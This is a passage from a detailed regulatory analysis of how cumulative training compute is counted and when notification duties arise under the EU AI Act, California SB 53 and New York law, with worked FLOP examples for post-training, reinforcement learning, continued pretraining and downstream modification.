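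A provider may also have to notify the Commission while it is still planning a model. When the Act's duties began on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected notice within two weeks from providers that had trained, were training or were planning to train a model above the threshold and meant to place it on the EU market afterwards. Providers cannot rely on keeping a model in-house to avoid notification, as *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns.

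Missing the deadline does not postpone the other duties. If the Commission discovers an unreported model above the threshold, it can designate the model as one with systemic risk, and the provider's obligations then date from the moment the model met the condition. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the Commission's new enforcement powers, which include restricting access to a model and fining its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

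### Six points at which a developer might know

Erben and colleagues divide a typical project into six points, each with a better estimate than the one before.

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer has | For notifying then | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate size, maximum compute available | Most time for the regulator to prepare | Very uncertain |
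| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data | Early notice with basic specifications | Still substantially uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and settings | Estimate rests on measurements | Methods may still change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips | High confidence before the main expense | Little time for the regulator |
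| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Direct measurement | Late for prevention |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Final total | Complete accuracy | Too late for prevention |

They favour the fourth point, when the company commits its resources. By then the estimate is good and the company has not yet spent most of the compute.

However, their lead times for it differ. The table gives days to two weeks before training. The report's summary puts sufficient certainty one to three weeks before, and its recommendation puts the final allocation of compute typically three to four weeks before. Notice is due within two weeks of knowing, so a company that knows four weeks ahead must notify at least two weeks before training starts, while one that first knows three days ahead has until day 11 of the run. None of these figures has legal force, and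 a company should use the date on which it actually knew.

For some companies that date will be well before the fourth point. The uncertainty of an early estimate matters only if it could put the model on the other side of the threshold. A company planning a model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP could overestimate by a factor of ten and still use 5 × 10^25, five times the EU threshold. It doesn't need scaling experiments to know that the model will exceed the threshold.

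At the planning stage, a large developer may not yet have a definite model, and the duty to notify concerns a particular model. The company could still cancel the project, divide the chips among several smaller models or use them to serve customers. The experts' fourth point therefore makes sense for large developers too, but because of the commitment to a model rather than the more accurate calculation. If the company firmly decided on the model months earlier, waiting until it has settled the last details of the configuration is hard to reconcile with "without delay".

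The six points also describe a project that starts from scratch. A developer planning a large round of post-training already has the architecture and may need few experiments, so several of the points can fall within days of each other. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer should notify once it is reasonably certain that the old and new compute together will pass the threshold. Continuous training needs a different trigger because it has no single moment of commitment.

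### What the notification must contain

Article 52 asks for the information necessary to demonstrate that the model has met the requirement. For a notice based on compute, the European Commission asks in particular for two things:

- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25;
- a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations it used where it lacked precise information.

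A provider that wants to argue that its model presents no systemic risk has to send more information, which should include the model's actual or predicted capabilities, for example benchmark results forecast from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the number of parameters, the training data and the tools the model will use. Before pretraining there is no model to test, so the provider will rely heavily on forecasts and comparisons.

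Erben and colleagues would ask every notifying provider for enough detail for the regulator to check the estimate. This includes the chips allocated to each phase, the expected utilisation and number format, the expected rate of hardware failures, the calculation method and its assumptions, the shortest and longest planned duration, and a timeline with milestones. They also propose notifying in stages, with a short first notice, a fuller one when training is complete, and another when the model is final.

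The Commission's shorter list suits an early notice, since a provider can supply both items before the run. But the AI Office can learn little from a single figure about when the model will be ready to evaluate. Adding the experts' timeline would give the Office that information with little extra work for the provider, because a company that has reserved thousands of chips must already have a schedule.

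### The US alternatives: a calendar and the start of training

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the lapsed federal proposal, would instead have set fixed reporting dates of 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each notice would have covered plans for the following six months.

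The first notice could have been brief. The department would then have sent questions about the training, the security of the parameters and safety test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct it. After reporting a run, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. According to Paul, Weiss, the department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

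For a run planned well ahead, this gives the regulator three to six months' warning. A run due to start on 10 October would appear in the April notice, and one due to start on 20 October would appear in the July notice. In the EU, Erben and colleagues expect a few weeks' warning at most.

The calendar works badly for quick decisions. If a company decided on 16 April to start a 60-day run the same day, the run would end by mid-June, a month before the next notice. The instruction to list activities planned for the next six months would not cover it. The main duty also applied to a company that "engages in" such a run, so the company would probably still have had to report it, but only after the run had ended. The EU deadline adapts to the speed of the project, but it depends on what the company knew and when.

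Under California's SB 53, a company can become a frontier developer once it has "initiated" training, but the statute doesn't define "initiated". Pilots of other, smaller models should not qualify, because the company has not yet begun training the frontier model. The natural starting point is the first update to the parameters that the company intends to develop into that model.

### A 60-day run

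Suppose a company plans to use 20,000 chips for 60 days. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the company expects 40% utilisation. The cluster then performs

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second,

or about 6.9 × 10^23 a day. In 60 days that comes to about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The run passes 10^25 after about 14.5 days, but the company knew it would as soon as it committed the chips. If it committed them ten days before the start, its notice is due by day 4. A company that wrongly counted the two weeks from the crossing would notify on about day 28, with compute already close to twice the threshold.

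The same run never reaches 10^26 operations, which would take about 145 days. By itself, it would not have required a notice under the US proposal, and it does not bring the company under SB 53 unless the company intends to add another 5.9 × 10^25 operations later. The proposal's separate trigger for computing clusters would not have applied either, because that trigger started at a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second and this cluster's peak is 2 × 10^19.

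### When the plan changes

Now suppose the company starts smaller, with 8,000 of the same chips for 30 days. Its estimate is 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it has no duty to notify and only has to monitor. Early results are good, so on day 20 it decides to add 12,000 chips from the end of day 25 and to continue until day 45.

The European Commission lets providers apply the hardware formula to each period with a constant number of chips and add the results:

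| Period | Chips | FLOP per day | FLOP in the period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 25 days | 8,000 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Next 20 days | 20,000 | 6.9 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Whole run | | | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The two weeks start on day 20, when the company makes the decision, so the notice is due by day 34. The total passes 10^25 halfway through day 30. If the company had waited until then and taken two more weeks, the notice would have arrived less than two days before the run ended.

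The decision date is less clear if the extension was always an option. A budget line the company may never use is weak evidence that the run will pass the threshold. A reservation for 12,000 extra chips is much stronger evidence, and under the Commission's "reasonably likely" standard, it could start the two-week notification period before anyone formally approves the longer run.

A run's growth can also matter after a first notice. If the Commission has accepted a provider's argument that its model presents no systemic risk, the provider must notify again when it learns of a substantial change in the facts behind that decision. Making the run much longer could well count as such a change. In California, extending the 60-day run to 150 days would bring the total to 1.04 × 10^26, and the company would become a frontier developer when it formed the intention to extend the run, not when the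 total passed 10^26.

Plans can also shrink. Suppose the company notifies the Commission of the 60-day run but scraps it on day 30, after 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It was right to notify, because it then expected the model to pass the threshold. If it starts again from random parameters and uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the new model is below the threshold, because it uses only lessons from the scrapped run. If it instead restarts from the day-10 checkpoint and uses another 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it carries over 6.9 × 10^24, and the model ends above the threshold at 1.6 × 10^25.

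## Fix the end: post-training, release and later updates

A developer can find where its count starts by working backwards from the finished model, but first it has to decide when the model is finished. Developers train a model further after pretraining, often use it internally before releasing it, and may keep updating it after release. A law could end the count at any of these stages.

### Possible end points

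Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses 1.2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. Halfway through that stage, the developer's engineers start using the model to write code. Tests before release reveal problems, and fixing them takes another 10^23 FLOP of training. After release, updates take 5 × 10^22 FLOP a month.

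| Where the count ends | Total | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of pretraining | 9.0 × 10^24 | All later training |
| First internal use | 9.6 × 10^24 | Half of the reinforcement learning, the fixes and the updates |
| End of planned post-training | 1.02 × 10^25 | The fixes and the updates |
| Release | 1.03 × 10^25 | The updates |
| No end while updates continue | 1.09 × 10^25 after a year | Nothing so far |

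The model is below the EU threshold at the first two end points and above it at the others.

Ending the count at pretraining was a fair approximation when later training used about 1% of the total compute. But small amounts of later training can change a model substantially. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% of its original training compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that reinforcement learning can also enable a model to do tasks it previously could not do, however much computation it used to answer. If only pretraining counted, a developer near a threshold would also have a reason to move work into later stages.

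First internal use makes sense as an end point if the concern is what a model might do inside the company, but it is hard to date. In each round of post-training, Meta used its latest chat model to generate training answers for Llama. If that was internal use, the count would have ended before most of the six rounds took place.

The model at the end of post-training is closer to what users receive, but the developer alone decides when post-training has finished, and the next update may restart it. Outsiders can see a release more easily, though one model may have several release dates. Suppose a company gives a model to outside testers in March, to American customers in April and to European customers in June. California's law does not treat giving a model to someone mainly for development or evaluation as deployment, so the company deploys the model in April under that law and places it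 on the EU market in June. Any training in May therefore falls after deployment under California's law but before the EU release.

If a training run has no end point, the count leaves nothing out, but the developer never gets a final total, and a model may pass the threshold long after its customers have come to depend on it.

### How much computation follows pretraining

The choice of end point matters more as post-training grows. DeepSeek-R1, whose developer used roughly 20% of its compute for post-training, is still a common reference point but is now old. Later figures are scarce. In its article on inference costs, Epoch AI describes the data on scaling up reinforcement learning as thin and says developers have probably made this training much more efficient since o1 and o3, OpenAI's early reasoning models. A newer model may therefore have gained more from reinforcement learning than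 R1 did without using a larger share of its compute.

Developers also release successive models without repeating pretraining. Cursor, a coding company, reports in *Composer 2.5* that it built the model on the same checkpoint as its predecessor, Composer 2. It credits the improvement to scaling up training, more complex reinforcement learning tasks and new learning methods. Ending the count at pretraining would give both models the same total.

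Stages within post-training vary enormously in size. For Tülu 405B, the open model whose preference training Erben and colleagues examined, that stage used about 150 million tokens. Updating the model takes 6 operations per parameter and token, and a comparison with its earlier state takes another 2, so the total is

8 × (405 × 10^9) × (150 × 10^6) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

This stage used about 1/80,000 as much compute as the original model's training, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. A developer could leave it out of the count without visibly changing the total, but leaving out a large reinforcement-learning stage would make a visible difference.

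A company that estimates these shares from its chip-hours needs a separate utilisation figure for each stage. When estimating training costs, Epoch AI assumes 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but 5–20% for reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating text, a less efficient use of the chips.

Suppose reinforcement learning takes 40% of a project's chip-hours. With the midpoint of each range, 12.5% for reinforcement learning and 25% for pretraining, its share of the FLOP is

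(0.4 × 0.125) ÷ (0.4 × 0.125 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 25%.

Across the ranges, the share could be anywhere from 9% to 47%. If the company applied the pretraining figure of 25% to every chip-hour, it would overstate its total by a quarter. That could lead it to notify a regulator about a model below the threshold.

### Counting reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an attempt at a task, such as a solution to a mathematics problem. A program or another model scores the attempt. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Writing an attempt requires a forward pass for each token, at about 2 FLOP per parameter, while learning from it takes the usual 6. Without the cost of scoring,

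reinforcement-learning compute ≈ active parameters × (6 × tokens used for updates + 2 × tokens generated).

Consider a model with 10^11 active parameters that learns from 1.5 trillion tokens of its own attempts:

| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 15 × 10^12 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Updates from its own attempts | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^12 | 0.9 × 10^24 |
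| Total without generation | | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| Generating the attempts | 2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^12 | 0.3 × 10^24 |
| Total with generation | | 1.02 × 10^25 |

The model passes the EU threshold only if the developer counts the compute used to generate attempts, and the developer should count it. The attempts are private training data generated by a model, and the European Commission tells providers to count the forward passes that produce such data. Erben and colleagues would leave out most synthetic data, but they include reinforcement-learning loops because the model's outputs determine what it trains on next. California's statute names reinforcement learning, and generating attempts is part of that process.

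The provider can't leave out work that it knows it did, even though the two totals differ by only 3% and the Commission accepts estimates that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. That margin is for uncertainty about a quantity. The Commission also asks for the result to be rounded to two significant figures, which turns 1.02 × 10^25 into 1.0 × 10^25. The presumption applies above 10^25, and the rounded figure looks as if the model has only reached that threshold, so the provider should give the unrounded figure in its description of the method.

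The formula assumes that scoring takes little compute. That is reasonable if a program checks a numerical answer, but less so if another large model reads every attempt. A scoring model of the same size would add one forward pass per token, or 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP in this example. Some developers also run a frozen copy of the original model to keep the new one from drifting too far from it. That would add another 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP.

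The Commission excludes the compute used to train a scoring model but does not mention the compute used to run one. Its general rule covers everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, which suggests that running a scoring model should count. The experts would also count it where the scores depend on the model in training, but they say that definitive guidance on reinforcement learning for reasoning needs more technical detail than developers have published.

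Generating answers can also take more compute than training on them. Meta generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and trained on the best one. If the answers are equally long, generating them takes 20 to 60 FLOP per parameter for every token kept, about three to ten times the 6 FLOP per parameter needed to train on it. The Commission counts the discarded answers, so a developer that records only the tokens it trained on would leave out most of the compute used in this stage.

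Reasoning models can write very long answers, and the simple formula gives too low a figure for these. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if most training uses texts longer than about 100,000 tokens.

### When counting ends under EU law

All of this work comes before release, so it counts on any reading of EU law. Updates after release are harder to classify, because recital 111 refers to work "prior to deployment", while the European Commission asks providers to keep monitoring compute afterwards.

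Two readings could reconcile them. The recital says cumulative compute "includes" the work before deployment, which does not necessarily exclude later work, and Article 51 sets no cut-off date. Alternatively, "deployment" could refer to the deployment of each version. Training for a November update would then count as work before deployment, even though it happens after the May release.

A provider could object that if all training counts, as the first reading holds, the drafters had almost no reason to include the words "prior to deployment". Ending the count at first release would also give providers and their customers more certainty.

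But ending the count at first release would allow a provider to release a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, double its training compute the following month and remain below the threshold. That would be hard to reconcile with a rule meant to identify the most capable models. Counting each version up to its own deployment avoids this gap and still gives the recital's words some meaning. In practice, it also agrees with the Commission's guidelines that providers should keep counting after release.

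If an update takes the model past 10^25, the provider has to notify the Commission and take on the additional duties while customers are already using the model. An open-source provider would also lose its exemption from some ordinary documentation duties, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. If the provider still offers the older version, the additional duties appear to cover that version too, since the Commission does not treat different stages of development as different models.

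The compute total can still matter after a model crosses the threshold. When a provider argues that its model is not among the most advanced, the Commission will consider how far the total exceeds 10^25. Further training may therefore weaken an argument the provider made when the total was 1.1 × 10^25.

The broad definition of a model is hard to apply when a provider makes two releases from one base. Suppose the base used 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and each release adds 1.5 × 10^24. If the provider trained the second release from the first, the second totals 1.1 × 10^25 and passes the threshold. If it trained both directly from the base, the parameters of each release reflect only 9.5 × 10^24.

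Yet under the Commission's lifecycle rule both releases belong to one model, and together they used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines do not explain how to count parallel branches like these. A combined total would not match the compute used for either release, so separate totals fit the purpose of the threshold better. The provider should still tell the Commission how it counted. Different rules apply if another company trains one of the branches.

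### US reports at release and after substantial changes

In California, the transparency report is due by the time the developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines deploying a model as letting an outside party use, change or copy it, or combine it with other software. A system card, the document in which many developers describe a model and its tests, can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

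The statute does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also interpret the phrase, but they do not have to publish a framework explaining how they do so.

The compute count depends on a different phrase, "other material modifications", so a change can add compute without requiring a new report. Suppose a developer has released a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Using another 2 × 10^25 operations to improve its Portuguese would add a tenth to the total, but might not substantially modify the model. A much smaller round of training that taught the model to carry out cyberattacks would barely change the total, but would be much more likely to require a report.

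A developer has to keep counting operations after release, because an update can also bring a model under the law for the first time. If a developer releases a model at 9.5 × 10^25 operations and later adds 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05 × 10^26. On the natural reading, the updated model is a new frontier model when the developer deploys it, and the developer must file a report even if the change is modest.

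New York will apply the same test from 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's compute definition, which includes later training, and the same wording on new and substantially modified models. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original RAISE Act did not require an equivalent transparency report (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

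California and New York both require some information before a model's release. Large developers must submit summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. In California they can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York the regulator must agree to it. The summaries cover models that a company uses for months before deployment or never deploys, but they need not include a model's compute total.

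California's boundary may change again. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider, among other factors, whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them. This is harder to tell when a model's compute total can rise after release.

### Models under continuous training

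Some developers may train a model continuously instead of in separate versions. The model then has no final compute total, and no single decision commits the developer to passing the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to notify could arise when a provider commits to a training programme whose projected total will exceed the threshold within a set period. They do not propose a length for that period.

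Suppose a provider releases a model after 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses 1.5 × 10^23 a month to update it. Its total after m months is

8.0 × 10^24 + m × 1.5 × 10^23.

After 13 months the total is 9.95 × 10^24, and during the fourteenth it passes 10^25. If the provider checks its projection at the end of each month, the length of the period determines when it must notify:

| How far ahead the provider must look | When the projection first exceeds 10^25 |
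| --- | --- |
| 6 months | Month 8 |
| 12 months | Month 2 |
| 18 months | At release |

A long period gives the regulator more warning but makes the provider rely on plans it may abandon. Six months seems too short if the regulator wants to evaluate the model before it crosses the threshold and may need more information first. Twelve months gives the regulator time to prepare, and many companies already set budgets a year ahead.

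The projection has to include all the compute already used to train the model. If the provider compared only the next year's training with the threshold, it would count 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP every year and never reach 10^25.

The EU has no fixed period, only the European Commission's "reasonably likely" standard. A provider with an open-ended plan for monthly updates could arguably foresee at release, more than a year in advance, that its model will pass the threshold. If it instead plans to retire the model after ten months, it would not expect the model to reach the threshold. A provider that replaces its model with one trained from scratch starts a new count instead of adding to the old one. Cursor, for example, announced that it was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

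Until regulators set a period, a provider that trains continuously can save a checkpoint and calculate the total at the end of each month. It should also record how much future training it has approved. The saved totals show when the model crossed the threshold, and the approved plans help show when the provider knew it would.

### Why answers to users do not count

A released model performs computation whenever someone uses it. A model with 10^11 active parameters that processes a trillion tokens a day uses about 2 × 10^23 FLOP daily. It would reach 10^25 FLOP in 50 days without any change to its parameters. If this computation counted, a popular model would pass the threshold sooner than an identical model with few users.

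Erben and colleagues leave out the computation used to answer users because it happens downstream, while the threshold is aimed at developers. A model may give better answers when it has more computation, which makes training compute a weaker measure of capability, but answering users does not train the model. The same operation does count when its output is used in training, so a search through possible answers is part of training if the model learns from the result rather than just giving it to a customer.

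Some answers to users also become training data. Suppose the provider keeps 1% of its model's answers and later trains on them. Generating those answers takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP a day, or 7.3 × 10^23 over a year. The European Commission's rule on private synthetic data would count this compute as well as the compute for the updates.

Counting only the answers the provider kept is more consistent with the Commission's reason for counting discarded samples, which is that the provider had to generate them to find the best ones. Here, the provider generated the answers for customers and would have done so anyway. Read literally, however, the rule might also include the other 99%, because providers must count the data they discard.

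The treatment changes if the provider generates four answers to a user's question, shows the user one and uses all four to decide what the model should learn. The three extra answers exist only for training, so the provider should count them even though a user's request prompted them.

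## Count continued pretraining and reused checkpoints

How compute is counted when an existing model is trained further depends first on who does the training. In the EU, a provider that continues training its own model adds the new compute to the model's existing total. A different company that does the same usually takes on no duties unless it uses more than a third of the original compute. The combined total can therefore pass 10^25 FLOP without anyone having to report it.

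### A developer returns to its own checkpoint

The European Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, so the compute used to produce a saved checkpoint counts toward any product the provider builds from it, whatever the product is called.

Several developers have disclosed this kind of reuse. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the base version of an earlier model, V3. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, built Kimi K2.5 by continuing to pretrain the base version of Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens. K2 has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot had originally pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the design formula:

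| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining K2 | 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 15.5 × 10^12 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Continued pretraining for K2.5 | 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| Total for K2.5 | | 5.9 × 10^24 |

Counting only the newer run would give half the correct figure. Two more rounds of the same size would take the total past the EU threshold, although no single round comes close to it.

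Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, shortly before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. If K2 was on the EU market by then, K2.5 appears to share K2's August 2027 compliance deadline, even though K2.5 came out in January 2026.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission's first draft, from April 2025, would have treated a provider's own modification as a distinct model once it used more than a third of the compute threshold for general-purpose models. Even with the final threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a third is 3.3 × 10^22, about a tenth of what Llama's supervised fine-tuning probably took. Large developers would have produced legally new models several times a year, each needing its own documentation. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the draft with the final text and concludes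 that, under the final text, the original provider's later work never creates a new model.

A provider might start a pretraining run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP from the parameters of an old model that took 10^24 FLOP to train. Under a literal reading of the guidelines, the result is still the old model, because the new run comes after the old model's large pretraining run. That is hard to accept when the new run uses 50 times as much compute. The new run also fits the Commission's description of a large pretraining run, since it builds most of the general capabilities. A provider that relied on the old model's deadline would be taking a considerable risk.

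The provider has to count 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP whether or not the model counts as new. The Commission tells providers to include the compute behind any existing parameters they build into a model, including parameters they use as its starting values. Whether the model is new does affect its deadline and paperwork.

### The one-third criterion for other companies

The Commission calls a company that changes someone else's model, without acting for the original provider, a downstream modifier. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That is hard to judge, so the guidelines add an indicative criterion:

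training compute of the modification ÷ training compute of the original model > 1/3

This is the same as asking whether the modification accounts for more than a quarter of the combined total. An outsider that repeated DeepSeek's post-training for R1, at about 20% of the total, would stay below the limit, but one that repeated Moonshot's work on K2.5, at 97% of the original, would far exceed it. The second outsider would become the provider of a modified model, although Moonshot only continued the lifecycle of its existing model by doing the same work.

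The Commission made the limit relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model is larger. A fixed limit would cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. If the number of parameters stays the same, the relative limit is in effect a limit on data. For example, Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on about 5.2 trillion more to reach the limit.

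That equivalence doesn't hold for methods that freeze most parameters. Erben and colleagues note that a frozen parameter takes about 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, because the software still has to pass the error back through it but doesn't calculate an update. A modifier using such a method could train on about half as many tokens as the original developer before reaching a third of the original compute. Since a method that updates perhaps 1% of a model still uses about two-thirds of the usual compute per token, a modifier that counts only the updated parameters will badly understate its compute.

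The Commission also explains why it ties duties to a change of this size. A modification above the limit will probably have used a lot of data, which matters for copyright and for the public summary of training content, and will probably have changed the model enough to interest regulators and companies building on it. If the original model had systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect that risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee at least some effects of smaller changes.

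None of this shows why the limit should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. The Commission presents the figure as an expectation about when models change significantly and offers no experiments to support it. It also says few modifications may meet the limit today, and its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". For example, AllenAI built Tülu 405B on Llama 3.1 405B. A third of Llama's compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold, and AllenAI's preference training took far less, about 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

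Modifications that use little compute can still have large effects. The 1.3-billion-parameter model that improved so much at mathematics after light fine-tuning would count as unchanged under the criterion. A modifier that knows it has transformed a model with a few per cent of the compute can't treat the criterion as a safe harbour, because the underlying test is whether the change was significant.

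### When the original figure is unknown

Few closed developers publish their training compute. A modifier that has not received the figure should first try to estimate it, for example from the model's parameters and training tokens. If it can't, the guidelines replace the original model's compute with a legal threshold:

| Original model | Limit if its compute is known | Limit if it is unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
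| General-purpose, no systemic risk | One third of its compute | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| General-purpose, with systemic risk | One third of its compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

For most models the fallback is stricter. A model normally falls into one of these classes because its compute exceeds the threshold, so a third of its actual compute would be more than a third of the threshold. The fallback can be more lenient in exceptional cases, such as when the Commission has designated a model with compute below 10^25 as having systemic risk.

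For a closed model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the modifier's limit is 3 × 10^24 FLOP if it knows the training compute, but the fallback limit is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 90 times lower. A company that fine-tunes this model with 10^23 FLOP therefore becomes a provider only because it doesn't have the original developer's compute figure. If the original model had been trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, the fallback limit would have been a hundred times higher.

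A modifier planning a large project should therefore ask for the compute total, and what it includes, when negotiating the licence. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also recommends that contracts address how responsibility is divided, since the Act does not settle who must comply after a modification.

Under the guidelines, the answer has to use the total compute for parameter updates alone if the original model has no systemic risk, and cumulative compute if it does. Dividing one kind of total by the other would give a meaningless ratio.

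### What a new provider has to do

When a modifier becomes a provider, its technical documentation has to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data used for it. If the modifier is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there, unless the open-source exemption applies.

The duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The new provider must notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties for models with systemic risk. It can't carry out most of these duties by looking only at the modification, because a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, for instance, may depend on both its original pretraining and the later training.

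### Who controls the weights

A model's weights are the parameters that determine how strongly its internal signals affect one another, though people often use the word for all of its parameters. A modifier that downloads the weights can train them on its own chips and keep the result. But many developers also sell fine-tuning through a programming interface. The customer uploads examples, the developer's software trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer can use the copy but doesn't receive its weights.

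In this second case, it is unclear who has modified the model. The Commission says the answer depends on the circumstances and that control over the weights may be an important factor. That factor points to the original developer, which runs the training and holds the weights, although the customer chose the data and the purpose.

If the developer modifies the model, the fine-tuning belongs to its own model's lifecycle, and the one-third criterion doesn't apply. This complicates counting when many customers fine-tune separate copies. A thousand customers might each use 10^21 FLOP, for a total of 10^24, but each copy reflects only its own customer's share. Adding all of that compute to the base model's would give a total that no copy actually has. Tracking the largest total behind any single copy is more sensible, and it is also the best way to treat a provider's own parallel branches.

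Control matters less when the original provider hires a contractor and gives it the weights. Because the contractor acts on the provider's behalf, the contractor's compute counts toward the provider's total, regardless of the amount.

### A model above the threshold with no one to report it

Suppose company A pretrains a model using 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes its parameters. Company B, which has no connection with A, trains the model further.

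| | B adds 2.5 × 10^24 | B adds 3.0 × 10^24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the original compute | 31% | 37.5% |
| Combined total | 1.05 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Is B a provider under the criterion? | No | Yes |
| Who must notify the Commission? | No one | B |

Both versions are above 10^25. In the second case, B becomes a provider and has to count the compute behind the parameters it started from, so its model passes the systemic-risk threshold even though A's never did. In the first case, B is not a provider, and A has no reason to count work that B did for its own purposes. If A later adopted B's version and developed it further, A would have to count B's compute and would pass the threshold.

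For a single modification, this gap has definite limits. With an original total of B₀, the largest addition that stays within the criterion is B₀/3, so the combined total can pass 10^25 only if

B₀ + B₀/3 > 10^25, or B₀ > 7.5 × 10^24.

The original must also be below 10^25, or A would already have had to notify. The gap therefore covers originals between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25, and modified models of up to about 1.33 × 10^25.

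Near the limit, a small error in estimating A's compute can change whether B counts as a provider. If A had actually used 7.4 × 10^24 instead of 8.0 × 10^24, B's addition of 2.5 × 10^24 would be 34% and B would be a provider. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so two competent estimates of A's compute could easily put B on different sides of the limit.

Reinforcement learning can add more compute that the ratio doesn't count. Because A's model has no systemic risk, the criterion compares only the compute used for parameter updates. If B used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for updates and another 0.5 × 10^24 to generate the model's attempts, the ratio would still be 31%, although the cumulative total would be 1.1 × 10^25, as in the second case.

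The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that B's training had changed the model significantly and treat B as a provider at 31%. B's model would then also be above the systemic-risk threshold. A company in B's position should test how far its model has changed before deciding that it has nothing to report.

### Chains of modifications

The gap grows when several companies modify the same model in turn. Let the first model use 10^24 FLOP, and let each of nine companies add 30% of the compute used so far. The total after nine steps is

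10^24 × 1.3^9 ≈ 1.06 × 10^25.

The total has grown 10.6-fold and passed the EU threshold, and no company has added more than a third of what it received.

| Company | Compute added | Total afterwards | Share of the model it received | Share of the first model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 3.0 × 10^23 | 1.30 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% |
| 2nd | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.69 × 10^24 | 30% | 39% |
| 3rd | 5.1 × 10^23 | 2.20 × 10^24 | 30% | 51% |
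| 6th | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.83 × 10^24 | 30% | 111% |
| 9th | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 | 30% | 245% |

This assumes that "original model" means the version each company received. That reading is natural because the company modifies that version and probably knows little about any earlier one. But the guidelines also use the term "original provider", and if none of the earlier modifiers became a provider, the only provider in the chain is the company that trained the first model. If "original model" means that first model, the second company's addition is 39% of the original, so the second company becomes a provider.

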